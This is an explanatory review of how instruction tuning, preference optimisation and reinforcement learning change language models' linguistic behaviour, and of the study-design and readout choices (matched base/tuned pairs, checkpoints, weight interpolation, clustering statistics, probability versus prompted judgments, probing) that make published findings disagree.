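# How instruction tuning and dialogue training change the linguistic behaviour of language models, and why studies disagree

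## What instruction tuning and dialogue training do to a model

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Developers first train it by next-token prediction on a huge body of text, mostly from the web. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually follows. Adjusting the network's weights to lower this loss over trillions of tokens yields a base model. Nobody labels the text or explains grammar to the model. It learns whatever it knows about verb agreement or pronouns because that knowledge makes the next token easier to predict.

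A base model continues text, which is often not what a user wants. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives two models the same opening words, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base names George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, an executive order, a convention on plant varieties, and the weekday on which 2009 began. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made from that model, writes one sentence naming Bush and one giving the dates of his two terms, then stops. Both outputs contain the right name in readable English, but they differ in what comes next and when the text ends.

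Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into an assistant such as Tülu 3. A tuned model is one that has had instruction tuning, preference optimisation or both.

### The stages of post-training

The standard sequence goes back to InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from its base model GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors to write good answers to prompts and to rank the model's own attempts. The written answers served for the first stage, instruction tuning: supervised training on pairs of an instruction and a good response. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, define its loss as the negative log-probability of the response given the instruction, averaged over all the pairs. For a single pair, with an instruction $x$, a response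 made of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$ and a model with weights $\theta$, that comes to

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

Supervised fine-tuning uses the pretraining loss but computes it only on the tokens of the response. The instruction is part of the model's input, but the model is trained to produce only the assistant's side of the exchange. InstructGPT's training set for this stage held about 13,000 prompts, and Tülu 3's holds about a million.

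Instruction tuning offers one response to imitate. Preference optimisation works from comparisons: people, or a model standing in for them, see two responses to a prompt $x$ and prefer one, $y_w$, to the other, $y_l$. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these choices to train a reward model, a network $r(x,y)$ that outputs a single score. Its training pushes up $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, the predicted probability of the human choice, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training maximises

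$$\mathbb{E}\,[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the instruction-tuned model it started from, and the second term penalises drift from that copy. A large $\beta$ keeps the model close to the copy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only on text like its training data, and because without the penalty the language model can end up producing only a few high-scoring responses.

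Their own method, known as DPO, drops the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact solution, in which the probability of a response is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Solving that for $r$ and putting the result into the formula for human choices makes an awkward normalising constant cancel, and leaves a loss on the language model alone. Let $h(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) / \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, which is positive when the model in training gives a response more probability than the starting model did. The loss is then

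$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big].$$

Lowering this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, compared with the starting model. The exact solution multiplies the starting model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward, so in theory preference optimisation only reweights responses the model could already produce. In practice this limit is weak, because a small $\beta$ can make a very rare response the most common one.

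Since late 2024, developers have added reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right or whether code runs, and the result serves as the reward. Models trained this way write out long chains of reasoning before they answer. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) explains that this helps because a model that answers immediately has to do all its computation in one or two tokens. Training has since become more complex. For some of the 2026 models that Lambert describes, developers train nine or more specialist models, each with its own reinforcement learning, and then combine their skills in a single model through a final round of training.

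Dialogue training means training on conversations, with or without instructions in them. In most assistants it happens during the stages described above. Some of the training examples have several turns. A chat template, which is a fixed set of special tokens and role labels, marks which words belong to the user and which to the assistant. Developers compute the loss on either the last assistant turn or all assistant turns. Facebook's BlenderBot and a few other chatbots learned mainly from conversations, but in present-day assistants conversations and instructions are mixed in the same data, so their effects are hard to separate.

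### Knowledge of language and its use

Linguists describe the issue here in terms of competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, and performance, the use of that knowledge on a given occasion, within the limits of memory and attention. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in 1965. For example, the sentence "The letter the clerk the manager hired lost arrived today" follows the rules of English, but most readers stumble over it. This is a problem of performance and does not show that the reader lacks the rule for relative clauses.

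When tuning changes a model's test score, it is nearly always unclear whether the model's knowledge has changed or only its habits. Ouyang and colleagues found that RLHF made their model worse than GPT-3 on several public language tasks, including reading comprehension, choosing the likely continuation of a passage, and translation from French. Mixing some ordinary next-token prediction back into the training reversed much of the decline. The model may have forgotten something, or it may only have acquired habits that interfered with the tasks, and the scores are consistent with both explanations. The training procedure doesn't settle the question either. Full instruction tuning can alter every weight in the network, so the old knowledge isn't guaranteed to survive, but the amount of new data is tiny compared with the pretraining text.

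### Evidence that the change is shallow

Many researchers have leaned towards the second explanation. In 2023 Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a decent assistant with 1,000 examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model gets almost all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that later training teaches it which format to use with users.

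The most direct support comes from *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), which compares a tuned model, Llama-2-7B-chat, with its base model token by token. The tuned model answered 1,000 queries, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, the base model ranked the possible next tokens, given the same query and partial answer. The tuned model's choice ranked first at 77.7% of positions and in the top three at 92.2%. The tokens outside the top three, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", mostly expressed style or caution. The models disagreed less later in the answer.

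In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt and colleagues trained base models on 1,030 responses with each instruction replaced by an empty string, so nothing in the data connected a question with its answer. Hewitt recalls expecting the model to produce nonsense, in a blog post of the same title. In head-to-head comparisons judged by another language model, the response-tuned Llama-2-7B beat a normally instruction-tuned one 43.3% of the time, where 50% would mean equal quality. The original base model won 2.4% of the time. OLMo-7B gave nearly the same result (43.7% against 4.7%), which matters because its developers had not deliberately put instruction data into its pretraining.

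This is probably because the base model had already learned to match responses to instructions. Base Llama-2-7B gave the right response a higher probability than the response to a different instruction in 80.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for the instruction-tuned version. But the base model gave other continuations, such as further questions, a higher probability than either response.

Hewitt and colleagues then tried adapting the base model without further training. They multiplied its probabilities by those from three hand-written rules: make ending the text more likely as the response gets longer, shift the probabilities of 15 fixed tokens, and penalise every token already used. The resulting model won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model, though many of its answers were still poor. This result helps answer a fair objection to the token counts, which is that the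 few tokens on which two models differ can be very hard to find. A weak chess program, for example, may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, yet finding the other 5% can still be very hard. For instruction following, simple rules are enough to find a good part of the tokens that differ.

Researchers dispute how far this applies to the models of 2026. In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) made the hypothesis measurable by looking for the shortest program that gets a given score from a given model. A program of 3,992 bits, about 500 bytes, raised a base model's English-to-French translation score from 22.6 to 34.4 on the BLEU scale, which measures overlap with a reference translation. In mathematics and instruction following, reaching the best attainable scores took a program of megabytes or even gigabytes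 with a base model, but a very short one with a tuned model. Lambert rejects the word "superficial" because reinforcement learning can teach a base model to reason at length and raise its scores on a range of tests, and the computing effort spent on it has risen steeply. On that account, the shallow view fits only light post-training. The models in the token and response-tuning experiments had light post-training by current standards, so those results are weaker evidence about recent reasoning models.

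None of these experiments tested grammar or the interpretation of pronouns, which is the larger gap for anyone interested in language. A win rate measures only which answer a judge preferred. The token comparison covers only text that the tuned model wrote, with the base model predicting each next token of that text, whereas most linguistic tests use sentences written by people. It also compares the ranks of tokens rather than their probabilities. Two models can agree on the most probable word while one gives the
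 second most probable word 30% and the other gives it 1%, and many measures in linguistics depend on such differences. Small disagreements also add up. If disagreements were independent across tokens, two models that agreed on 77.7% of tokens would produce the same twenty-token sentence less than 1% of the time.

The three rules show how much a model's ability to follow instructions can diverge from its ability to estimate ordinary English. A penalty on every token already used makes a model better at following instructions, but it distorts the model's estimates of ordinary English because it also penalizes common words like "the" and "of".

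*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026) traces the parts of a network that handle subject-verb agreement in different languages, and compares five base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Tuning did not consistently make these parts more or less similar across languages. This fits the view that tuning leaves grammar unchanged but does not prove it, because tuning could change the parts for two languages in the same way and leave them just as similar.

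### Three questions that studies often merge

Researchers can ask three different questions about how a model handles a sentence beginning "The key to the cabinets". The first is whether the model has the rule that the verb agrees with "key". The second is whether it answers correctly when asked if "The key to the cabinets are on the table" is grammatical. The third is whether it behaves like people, who know the rule but still sometimes write "are" because a plural noun comes just before the verb. A model that never makes mistakes scores perfectly on the second question but poorly on the third, because human-likeness in this sense includes people's errors and their variation.

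The first question is about competence and the other two are about performance, but no test measures competence directly. Even the probability a model gives to a sentence is behaviour, and the same model can score differently when tested on probabilities than when tested on answers to prompts.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model can represent a distinction internally and still answer wrongly. The study tested six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. For each judgment, Laubrock trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's internal states, and compared their results with the model's answers. On telling German texts written by people from those written by AI, the probes separated the two well, but the models' answers did not and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. Post-training made the answers worse, by an average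 of 0.34 on a sensitivity scale where 0 is chance. On judging negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", the probes scored at or near the maximum in every model. Several base models still answered badly, and post-training corrected this.

So the same kind of training made one judgment worse and another better, although the models contained the information needed for both. A researcher who had looked only at the answers would have reported that the models lost knowledge in the first case and gained it in the second. Neither task concerns grammar, but researchers could make the same mistake when they ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical. Calling the effect of training "shallow" could also mislead. In the two models whose developers had released a checkpoint for each stage, the authorship judgments changed with instruction tuning, and Laubrock traced the change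 to weights in the network's early layers, far from the output.

Neither probes nor accuracy scores measure human-likeness, so it has to be tested separately. The training objectives give no reason to expect it to rise with correctness. Instruction tuning trains a model to imitate careful written answers, and preference optimisation rewards it for producing text that people like to read, not for reading, writing and making mistakes as they do.

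## Choosing models whose difference is the training

To attribute a difference in behaviour to tuning, a researcher needs two models that differ only in their tuning. The closest available option is a matched pair, which consists of a base model and the tuned model made from it. They share an architecture, a size and a pretraining corpus, so a difference in their behaviour comes either from post-training or from the way the researcher tested them.

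Comparing unmatched models can get even the direction of the effect wrong. In *Improving Instruct Models for Free*, İrsoy, Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 18 matched pairs on 21 standard language tasks, such as classification and question answering, with a few solved examples in each prompt. Tuning lowered the score of Llama-2 7B by 1.4 points and that of Llama-3 8B by 1.1. Yet comparing base Llama-2 7B (51.9) with Llama-3 8B Instruct (58.3) would suggest that tuning adds 6.4 points, because the base Llama-3 8B was already 7.5 points better than the base Llama-2 7B. Comparing models of different sizes can mislead in the same way. Llama-3 70B Instruct beat the base Llama-3 8B by 7.2 points, although tuning lowered the 70B model's score by 1.9 points.

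Models from different makers usually differ in several ways at once. For example, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on different text from Qwen 3 32B, a model of the same size, and on about a sixth as many tokens.

A base model and its tuned version also need to be tested in the same way. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, gave each model 20 attempts at school mathematics problems and found that tuned Llama3-70B, without examples in the prompt, scored 32.7 points below its base. But the base models had to start each attempt with a different first token, whereas the tuned models sampled at random and so could repeat themselves. Some of the gap may therefore come from the sampling, and the researchers left the test with identical sampling to future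 work.

Prompts cause a similar problem, because a base model often needs worked examples to answer at all, and it also copies their format. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) handles this by prompting the base model twice, once with lists and bold type in the examples and once without. Laubrock gave both models in each pair the same plain prompt, and marked a comparison as confounded if only the tuned model had its chat template.

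### Comparing one stage with the next

A matched pair can show that post-training changed something, but not which stage changed it. Identifying the stage requires checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Most developers publish only the final model. The main exception is the Allen Institute for AI, which released OLMo 2 with its training data, code and thousands of checkpoints (*2 OLMo 2 Furious*, 2025). The institute also released every stage of Olmo 3. Some checkpoints fall within a stage. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026) uses six from the training of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, saved every 60 steps.

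Laubrock's finding that authorship judgments changed with instruction tuning comes from such checkpoints. On textbook summaries, OLMo 2's sensitivity was −0.12 in the base model, −0.50 after instruction tuning, −0.46 after preference optimisation and −0.44 in the final model. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports a similar pattern in the same model's recall, which improved mostly with instruction tuning. Failures on a recall task fell from 194 in 400 to 58 after instruction tuning, then to 49 and 48 after the later stages.

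*Decodable In-Context State* warns against concluding that imitating written answers changes a model more than preference optimisation does, because comparisons of public checkpoints are observational. Each stage brings a new objective, new data and a different amount of training, and it starts from the model the previous stage produced. Perhaps whichever kind of training came first would show the largest change.

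Olmo 3 shows how much depends on the training recipe. Its developers trained three models from the same 7B base: Think, which reasons at length before answering; Instruct, which answers directly; and RL-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without prior instruction tuning or preference optimisation. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how much 16 answers to the same prompt differed in meaning. The table gives the change in this variety at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 tasks.

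| Recipe | Instruction tuning | Preference optimisation | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

Even with a perfectly matched pair of models, a study that used RL-Zero as its tuned model would report that tuning barely affects variety, while one that used Think would report a collapse in variety.

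The second row is also easy to misread, because Instruct's instruction tuning started from Think after Think's own instruction tuning, rather than from the base model. Only 38% of the variety was left at that point, and Instruct's tuning brought it back up to 62%. The Instruct data therefore raised variety, though the table seems to show a loss. The same starting point affects how to read Laubrock's results. On newspaper articles, sensitivity was 0.60 in the base model, 0.08 after Think's instruction tuning and −0.28 after Instruct's. Instruct's total fall from the base model is 0.88, but its own data account for only 0.36 of that.

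Researchers who can afford it avoid these problems by training the models themselves. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) trained three base models with both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, using five random seeds for each combination, for 30 runs in all. Supervised fine-tuning gave better task scores on Llama and Gemma, so the study also selected the checkpoint from each supervised run that scored closest to the matching reinforcement-learning run. Without this matching, a difference between the methods might only have reflected how well each model had learned the task. Open training recipes also allow experiments on earlier stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reran OLMo 2's published later training for a treated model and a control, with the same post-training settings for both.

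### Partial adaptation

When a developer has released only the two ends of the process, it is still possible to build models in between. İrsoy and colleagues used a method called partial adaptation, which William Fleshman and Benjamin Van Durme proposed in 2024. Subtract the base model's weights $W_B$ from the tuned model's weights $W_I$, then add back only a fraction $\lambda$ of the difference:

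$$W_\lambda = W_B + \lambda\,(W_I - W_B), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

The interpolated model is the base model at $\lambda = 0$ and the tuned model at $\lambda = 1$, and the models in between need no further training. Testing them at steps of one eighth gives a dose-response curve, which shows how behaviour changes as $\lambda$ increases.

On the few-shot tasks, all 18 curves peaked below $\lambda = 1$. In 17 of them, an intermediate model beat both the base model and the fully tuned one. The exception was Mixtral 8x22B, which did best as a base model. The largest gain over the better of the two was 2.5 points, for Llama-3 8B at $\lambda = 4/8$. But on AlpacaEval, which tests instruction following by having a language model judge answers to open-ended requests, the intermediate models that did best on the few-shot tasks had win rates 0.9 to 16.6 points below those of the fully tuned versions.

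These gains are probably a little too high, because İrsoy and colleagues measured them on the same tasks they used to choose the best of nine settings. It is also not very striking that no curve peaked at $\lambda = 1$, since all 18 models would miss that setting about 12% of the time if peaks fell at random among the nine. It is better evidence that 13 of the 18 peaked at 3/8, 4/8 or 5/8, because we would expect only six to do so by chance.

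The curves also show changes that comparing only the base and tuned models would miss. Llama-3.1 70B scored 69.0 as a base model and 69.8 when tuned, which looks like almost no effect, but halfway between them it scored 71.3. A linguist could use the method in the same way, since a score that changes smoothly with $\lambda$ is more likely to reflect tuning than one that changes erratically. However, $\lambda$ is a position on a straight line between two sets of weights, and training may not have followed that line, so the method can't show when a change happened.

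### Removing the instructions

Instruction tuning gives a model more text to learn from as well as instructions to follow. To separate the two effects, researchers train a control model on the same data with the instructions removed. Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) did this in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* with FLAN, a 137-billion-parameter Google model tuned on more than 60 datasets rewritten as instructions. For translation, the control model was trained on "The dog runs." and the French sentence, with no request to translate. It did much worse than FLAN on types of task neither had trained on, so the extra data alone didn't explain FLAN's gains. *Instruction-tuning Aligns LLMs to the Human Brain* (2023) uses the same kind of control when comparing models with brain recordings.

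One weakness of this control is that a model trained without instructions can still learn to follow them. Hewitt and colleagues, whose response-tuned models came close to instruction-tuned ones, also trained Llama-2-7B on single narrow tasks. A version trained only on poems won 22.9% of comparisons against a normally instruction-tuned model, and one trained only on school mathematics won 23.7%. A version trained on chess games won 2.1%, about the same as the base model. If a control model trained on full prose answers matches the tuned model on a language test, instruction following may still explain the result, because the control has learned much of it too.

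These results are compatible with Wei and colleagues' finding because different text remained in the training data. FLAN's control learned from bare task outputs, such as a label or a translated sentence, while Hewitt and colleagues kept whole assistant-style answers.

Laubrock used more specific controls, training five versions of the OLMo 2 base model on the same 20,000 conversations. Four of them were also trained on about 2,000 short judgments of news articles. Three of these learned to judge whether AI wrote the article, from labels that were correct, random, or based on a stereotype about formal writing. The fourth learned to answer an unrelated question about the article's topic. Comparing the versions trained on correct and random labels separates the effect of the information in the labels from the effect of practice with the question. Correct labels improved judgments of newspaper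 and textbook passages but reversed them on chat messages, where the signs of AI authorship are different.

### Base models that have already seen instructions

All of these designs assume that the base model is untouched by instruction data, which is often false for recent models. Ettinger and colleagues document this for Olmo 3. Between the main pretraining and post-training, they ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens of selected text. Of those tokens, 1.1% came from the instruction data of Tülu 3, 5.0% from Flan (a collection that grew out of Wei and colleagues' work), and about 8% from written-out reasoning, much of it generated by other models. They included the instruction and reasoning data deliberately. In a trial, adding it to the mix raised the average base-model score from 48.8 to 50.7, with gains in every category.

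None of this is obvious from the output of the released model, which is called a base model. When the training data included the chat template's special tokens, base models kept printing them, and the score on one mathematics test fell from 49 to 0. Ettinger and colleagues therefore removed the tokens from the data.

Comparing Olmo 3 Base with Olmo 3 Instruct therefore measures the effect of *further* instruction data, and may well understate the effect of instruction data as a whole. This matters particularly for linguistic tests, because Wei and colleagues' original task collection included coreference problems. If a base model's developers reused these problems, the model may already have been trained on them as instructions.

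One remedy is to use an earlier checkpoint. *Too Categorical to be Human* (2025), a study of emotion concepts, includes an Olmo 3 checkpoint from before midtraining. But that checkpoint comes from step 999,000 of about 1.41 million in the first stage, so it lacks nearly a third of the ordinary pretraining as well as all the mathematics and code added in midtraining. The last checkpoint of the first stage would be better, though it also lacks the midtraining text. The alternative is to use an older base model, such as the first OLMo.

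Many models have no public base version to test. Makers of the strongest closed models rarely release one, and some makers of open-weight models don't either. Ettinger and colleagues note that Qwen 3 32B has no public base. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) reports that Microsoft withheld the base version of Phi-4 over safety concerns. Researchers have learned about the effect of tuning almost entirely from open-weight models, so applying their findings to the closed assistants that most people use is an extrapolation.

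### Model pairs are the sample

A test with 1,000 sentences gives 1,000 scores per model, but they are all evidence about one pair. Any peculiarity of that developer's recipe affects every sentence, and adding sentences doesn't average it out. Treating repeated measurements of one thing as independent is known as pseudoreplication. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, gives a formula from survey research for what it costs. The number of measurements has to be divided by

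$$1 + \rho\,(n - 1),$$

where $n$ is the number of measurements in each cluster and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Take three model pairs, 1,000 sentences each and a modest $\rho$ of 0.05. The divisor is about 51, so 3,000 measured changes carry as much information as 59 independent ones. With a million sentences per pair the figure would rise only to 60.

Laubrock's analysis follows this principle. Six model families and three kinds of text gave 18 comparisons, but the main test of the decline in authorship judgments used the six family averages ($p = 0.012$). Using the 18 comparisons instead gave $p = 0.003$, which Laubrock considers too optimistic.

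*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) treats the models as fixed and the questions as a random sample, which suits someone choosing between six particular models. A study that makes a claim about what tuning does in general needs pairs of models from several makers as its sample.

When a study compares only a few pairs of models, "no significant difference" is weak evidence that tuning has no effect. Suppose the score falls in every pair. If tuning had no effect, and rises and falls were equally likely, all $n$ pairs would change in the same direction with probability $2 \times (1/2)^n$. That is 0.25 for three pairs, 0.06 for five and 0.03 for six, so a test that counts only directions can't reach the usual 0.05 threshold with fewer than six. Using the sizes of the changes helps only a little. If three pairs change by −1, −3 and −5 points,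 the average is −3 and the 95% confidence interval runs from −8 to +2. The result isn't significant, but it is compatible with a loss of eight points. To show that nothing changed, a study needs an interval narrow enough to exclude any change that would matter.

Plečko and colleagues compared five pairs of base and tuned models on their knowledge of American population statistics. They concluded in the main text that tuning doesn't substantially change performance, but they report in the appendix that the tuned model did at least as well as its base in every family.

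### Effects that depend on size

Averaging can also hide an effect completely. In this invented example, a researcher tests four matched pairs on pronoun interpretation and records the percentage of correct answers.

| Parameters | Base | Tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 60 | 54 | −6 |
| 4 billion | 68 | 66 | −2 |
| 16 billion | 75 | 77 | +2 |
| 64 billion | 81 | 87 | +6 |
| Average | 71 | 71 | 0 |

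The average change is zero, though tuning changed every model's score. Someone who tested only the two small pairs would report that tuning lowers the score by four points, while someone who tested only the two large pairs would report that it raises the score by four. The two reports would seem to conflict, though each would be right about its own models. Plotting the change against model size explains the disagreement, because the change rises by four points with each fourfold increase in size and crosses zero at 8 billion parameters.

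With real, noisy data, the equivalent is a regression in which the effect of tuning may vary with size. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026), a study of multilingual knowledge, uses a model of this kind that can be adapted. Let $p$ be the probability of a correct answer, $P$ the number of parameters, and $T$ equal 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model. Then

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log P + \beta_2 T + \beta_3\, T \log P + a_f + b_f \log P + c_f T + v_i.$$

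The coefficient $\beta_3$ shows how the effect of tuning changes with size. The terms $a_f$ and $b_f$ give each model family its own starting level and growth with size, and $v_i$ accounts for differences in difficulty between test items. The term $c_f T$, added to the published model, lets the effect of tuning differ between families. Without it, the regression would again treat every sentence as independent evidence about tuning.

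The effect of tuning can reverse with model size. Wei and colleagues tuned models of five sizes and found that tuning hurt performance on new kinds of task at 8 billion parameters and below, but helped at 68 and 137 billion. They suggest that the training tasks used up the small models' capacity. Munjal and colleagues found the opposite trend on a set of 500 mathematics problems, where tuning raised Llama3-3B's score from 29.0% to 67.2% but often did nothing for the largest models. The difference may arise because Wei and colleagues tested tasks that were absent from the tuning data, whereas recent post-training includes a lot of mathematics. Since larger models can benefit either more or less from tuning, researchers have to check the effect of size for each behaviour, including implicit causality, the way a verb such as "annoy" guides the reading of a later pronoun.

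Tuning recipes vary as much as model sizes do. İrsoy and colleagues found that tuning raised the few-shot score in nine pairs and lowered it in nine, for an average change of −0.3 points. Among Meta's models, it lowered the score in all four Llama-2 and Llama-3 pairs but raised it in all five later pairs, from Llama-3.1 to Llama-3.3.

### A checklist for published comparisons

1. Did each tuned model come from the base model it is compared with? If the two differ in size, generation or maker, the result says little about tuning.
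2. What did the tuned model's training start from? Model names can mislead, as with Olmo 3 Instruct.
3. What was in the base model's late pretraining? If the developer doesn't say, assume that it may have included instructions.
4. Which kinds of post-training did the tuned models have? A result for one recipe may not hold for another.
5. Did both models get the same prompt, the same sampling and the same grading? Munjal and colleagues found that changing the grading program cut the base model's lead over tuned Qwen3-14B from 10.8 points to 0.8.
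6. If the study credits a particular stage or ingredient, did the researchers vary it themselves, or only compare public checkpoints?
7. If there is a control without instructions, what was left in its training data?
8. How many pairs are there, and from how many makers? Ignore a small $p$-value that comes from counting sentences.
9. If the study reports no effect, how large an effect could it have missed?
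10. Are there results for each pair, and do they change with size? An average alone isn't enough.
11. Do the tables look right? In Munjal and colleagues' results on clinical calculations, two different base models, SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, have identical scores in six of seven categories. That may be a copying error, and the two largest gaps between base and tuned models in that table depend on those rows.

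## Choosing how to read a model's answer

Even with a matched pair of models, the apparent effect of tuning can depend on the readout, the procedure that turns a model's output or internal state into a score. In *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments*, Ide, Nishida and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-3 70B and its tuned version on BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 English minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in one feature that makes one of them unacceptable. The base model scored higher when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two sentences (79.6% against 77.1%), but the tuned model scored higher when they asked the models whether each sentence was acceptable (88.9% against 73.6%).

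### Sentence probability

The simplest readout involves no question. The researcher feeds the model a sentence $s$ with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$ and adds up their log-probabilities:

$$\mathrm{LP}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}).$$

The input is just "The key to the cabinets is on the table", and then the same sentence with "are". The model gets the pair right if the sentence with "is" has the higher sum of log probabilities. The words before the verb have the same probabilities in both sentences, so only the verb and the words after it affect the result.

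This readout assumes that the sentences differ in nothing else that affects probability, such as length or the frequency of their words. Longer sentences tend to get lower sums, so some researchers divide the sum by the number of tokens. On BLiMP, this division lowered the accuracy of all six models that Ide and colleagues tested.

A variant puts the sentence in a frame, for example "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable. The key to the cabinets is on the table." The score is $\mathrm{LP}(f + s)$, where $f$ is the frame. The frame's tokens also cancel out, so the frame can only help by changing how the model predicts the sentence after it. Adding the frame raised accuracy in all six models. This variant assumes that the model uses the frame to predict what comes next.

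### Yes or No, 1 or 2

The other common readouts use metalinguistic prompting, which means asking the model in words for a judgment about language. A researcher might write "Is this sentence grammatical? Answer Yes or No", add the sentence, and compute

$$Y(s) = \frac{P(\text{Yes} \mid s)}{P(\text{Yes} \mid s) + P(\text{No} \mid s)}.$$

This requires the model to understand the question and to know what "grammatical" means. It also invites a bias towards "Yes", which Vittoria Dentella and colleagues reported in three language models in 2023. Suppose $Y$ is 0.95 for the acceptable sentence and 0.80 for the unacceptable one. With a cut-off of 0.5 the model accepts both and gets one of them wrong, but if the researcher compares the two values, it gets the pair right. The comparison removes any bias that affects both sentences equally. Pasternak (2026), in *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic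 assessment of language models*, counts a pair as correct when

$$\log P(\text{Yes} \mid g) + \log P(\text{No} \mid b) > \log P(\text{Yes} \mid b) + \log P(\text{No} \mid g),$$

where $g$ is the acceptable sentence and $b$ the unacceptable one. This is equivalent to comparing the two values of $Y$.

In forced choice, the model sees both sentences with labels: "Which sentence is better? 1) The key to the cabinets is on the table. 2) The key to the cabinets are on the table. Answer 1 or 2." The model now has to connect each label with its sentence, and it may prefer one label whatever the sentences are. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, therefore ran each question in both orders. Let $c_1$ be the prompt with the acceptable sentence first and $c_2$ the prompt with it second. The preference for the acceptable sentence is

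$$\Delta = \frac{1}{2}\left[\log\frac{P(1 \mid c_1)}{P(2 \mid c_1)} + \log\frac{P(2 \mid c_2)}{P(1 \mid c_2)}\right].$$

If a bias toward the label 1 adds a constant to the first logarithm, it subtracts the same constant from the second, so the two effects cancel.

Ide and colleagues instead put the sentences in random order, which balances the test, but a model's preference for one option still affects its score. The base version of Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B chose option A for 70.1% of pairs and scored 76.5%. Since A was right about half the time, the model must have wrongly chosen A for about 22% of pairs and B for only about 2%. The tuned version chose A for 45.9% of pairs and scored 80.5%. Its four-point advantage may come from a weaker preference for A rather than a better grasp of grammar.

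### Free generation

The researcher can also let the model write its answer and then classify the text. The score is the share of answers that are correct, so no probability formula is needed. The prompt can be the same as before, but a person or program must be able to tell which answer the text gives.

There is a good case for judging tuned models by their written answers. *My Answer is C* (2024) compares a model's written answers to multiple-choice questions with the options whose labels have the highest probability as the first token. The two often disagreed, especially on sensitive topics, where a model may refuse to answer. First-token scores also depended more on the prompt's format and the order of the options. A follow-up, *Look at the Text* (2024), finds that written answers were more robust to changes in the questions. The two methods were similarly robust only for Mistral's model,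 whose first token usually matched its written answer.

A written answer gives less information than a probability because it doesn't show how close the decision was, and base models may not give an answer at all. However, written answers may be the only option with a closed model. In 2023, for example, OpenAI removed access to arbitrary token probabilities for one of its models.

### Probing

Probes, which Laubrock also used, read a model's internal states instead of its output. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) fed bare sentences from minimal pairs to three base models and their chat versions, and recorded the internal state at the last token of each sentence. They then trained a logistic regression on these states to separate acceptable from unacceptable sentences, and tested it on held-out sentences.

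A classifier can succeed for reasons unrelated to the model, for instance by memorising sentences that occur more than once. As a control, He and colleagues replaced each sentence's internal state with a fixed random vector and trained the classifier again. If $a$ is the score on real states and $r$ the score on random vectors, the corrected score is

$$a\left(1 + \frac{0.5 - r}{0.5}\right) = 2a(1-r).$$

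The correction leaves a probe's score of 0.95 unchanged if the random vectors score 0.5, but lowers it to 0.76 if they score 0.6. It is crude, since a control score of 0.45 would raise the result to 1.045, above the maximum. The control also can't reveal a probe that uses a telltale word as a shortcut, because random vectors contain no information about individual words.

Probing does not depend on whether the model understands a prompt, but it assumes that the model uses the information a classifier can find. In this study, tuning hardly changed the probes' scores on grammar.

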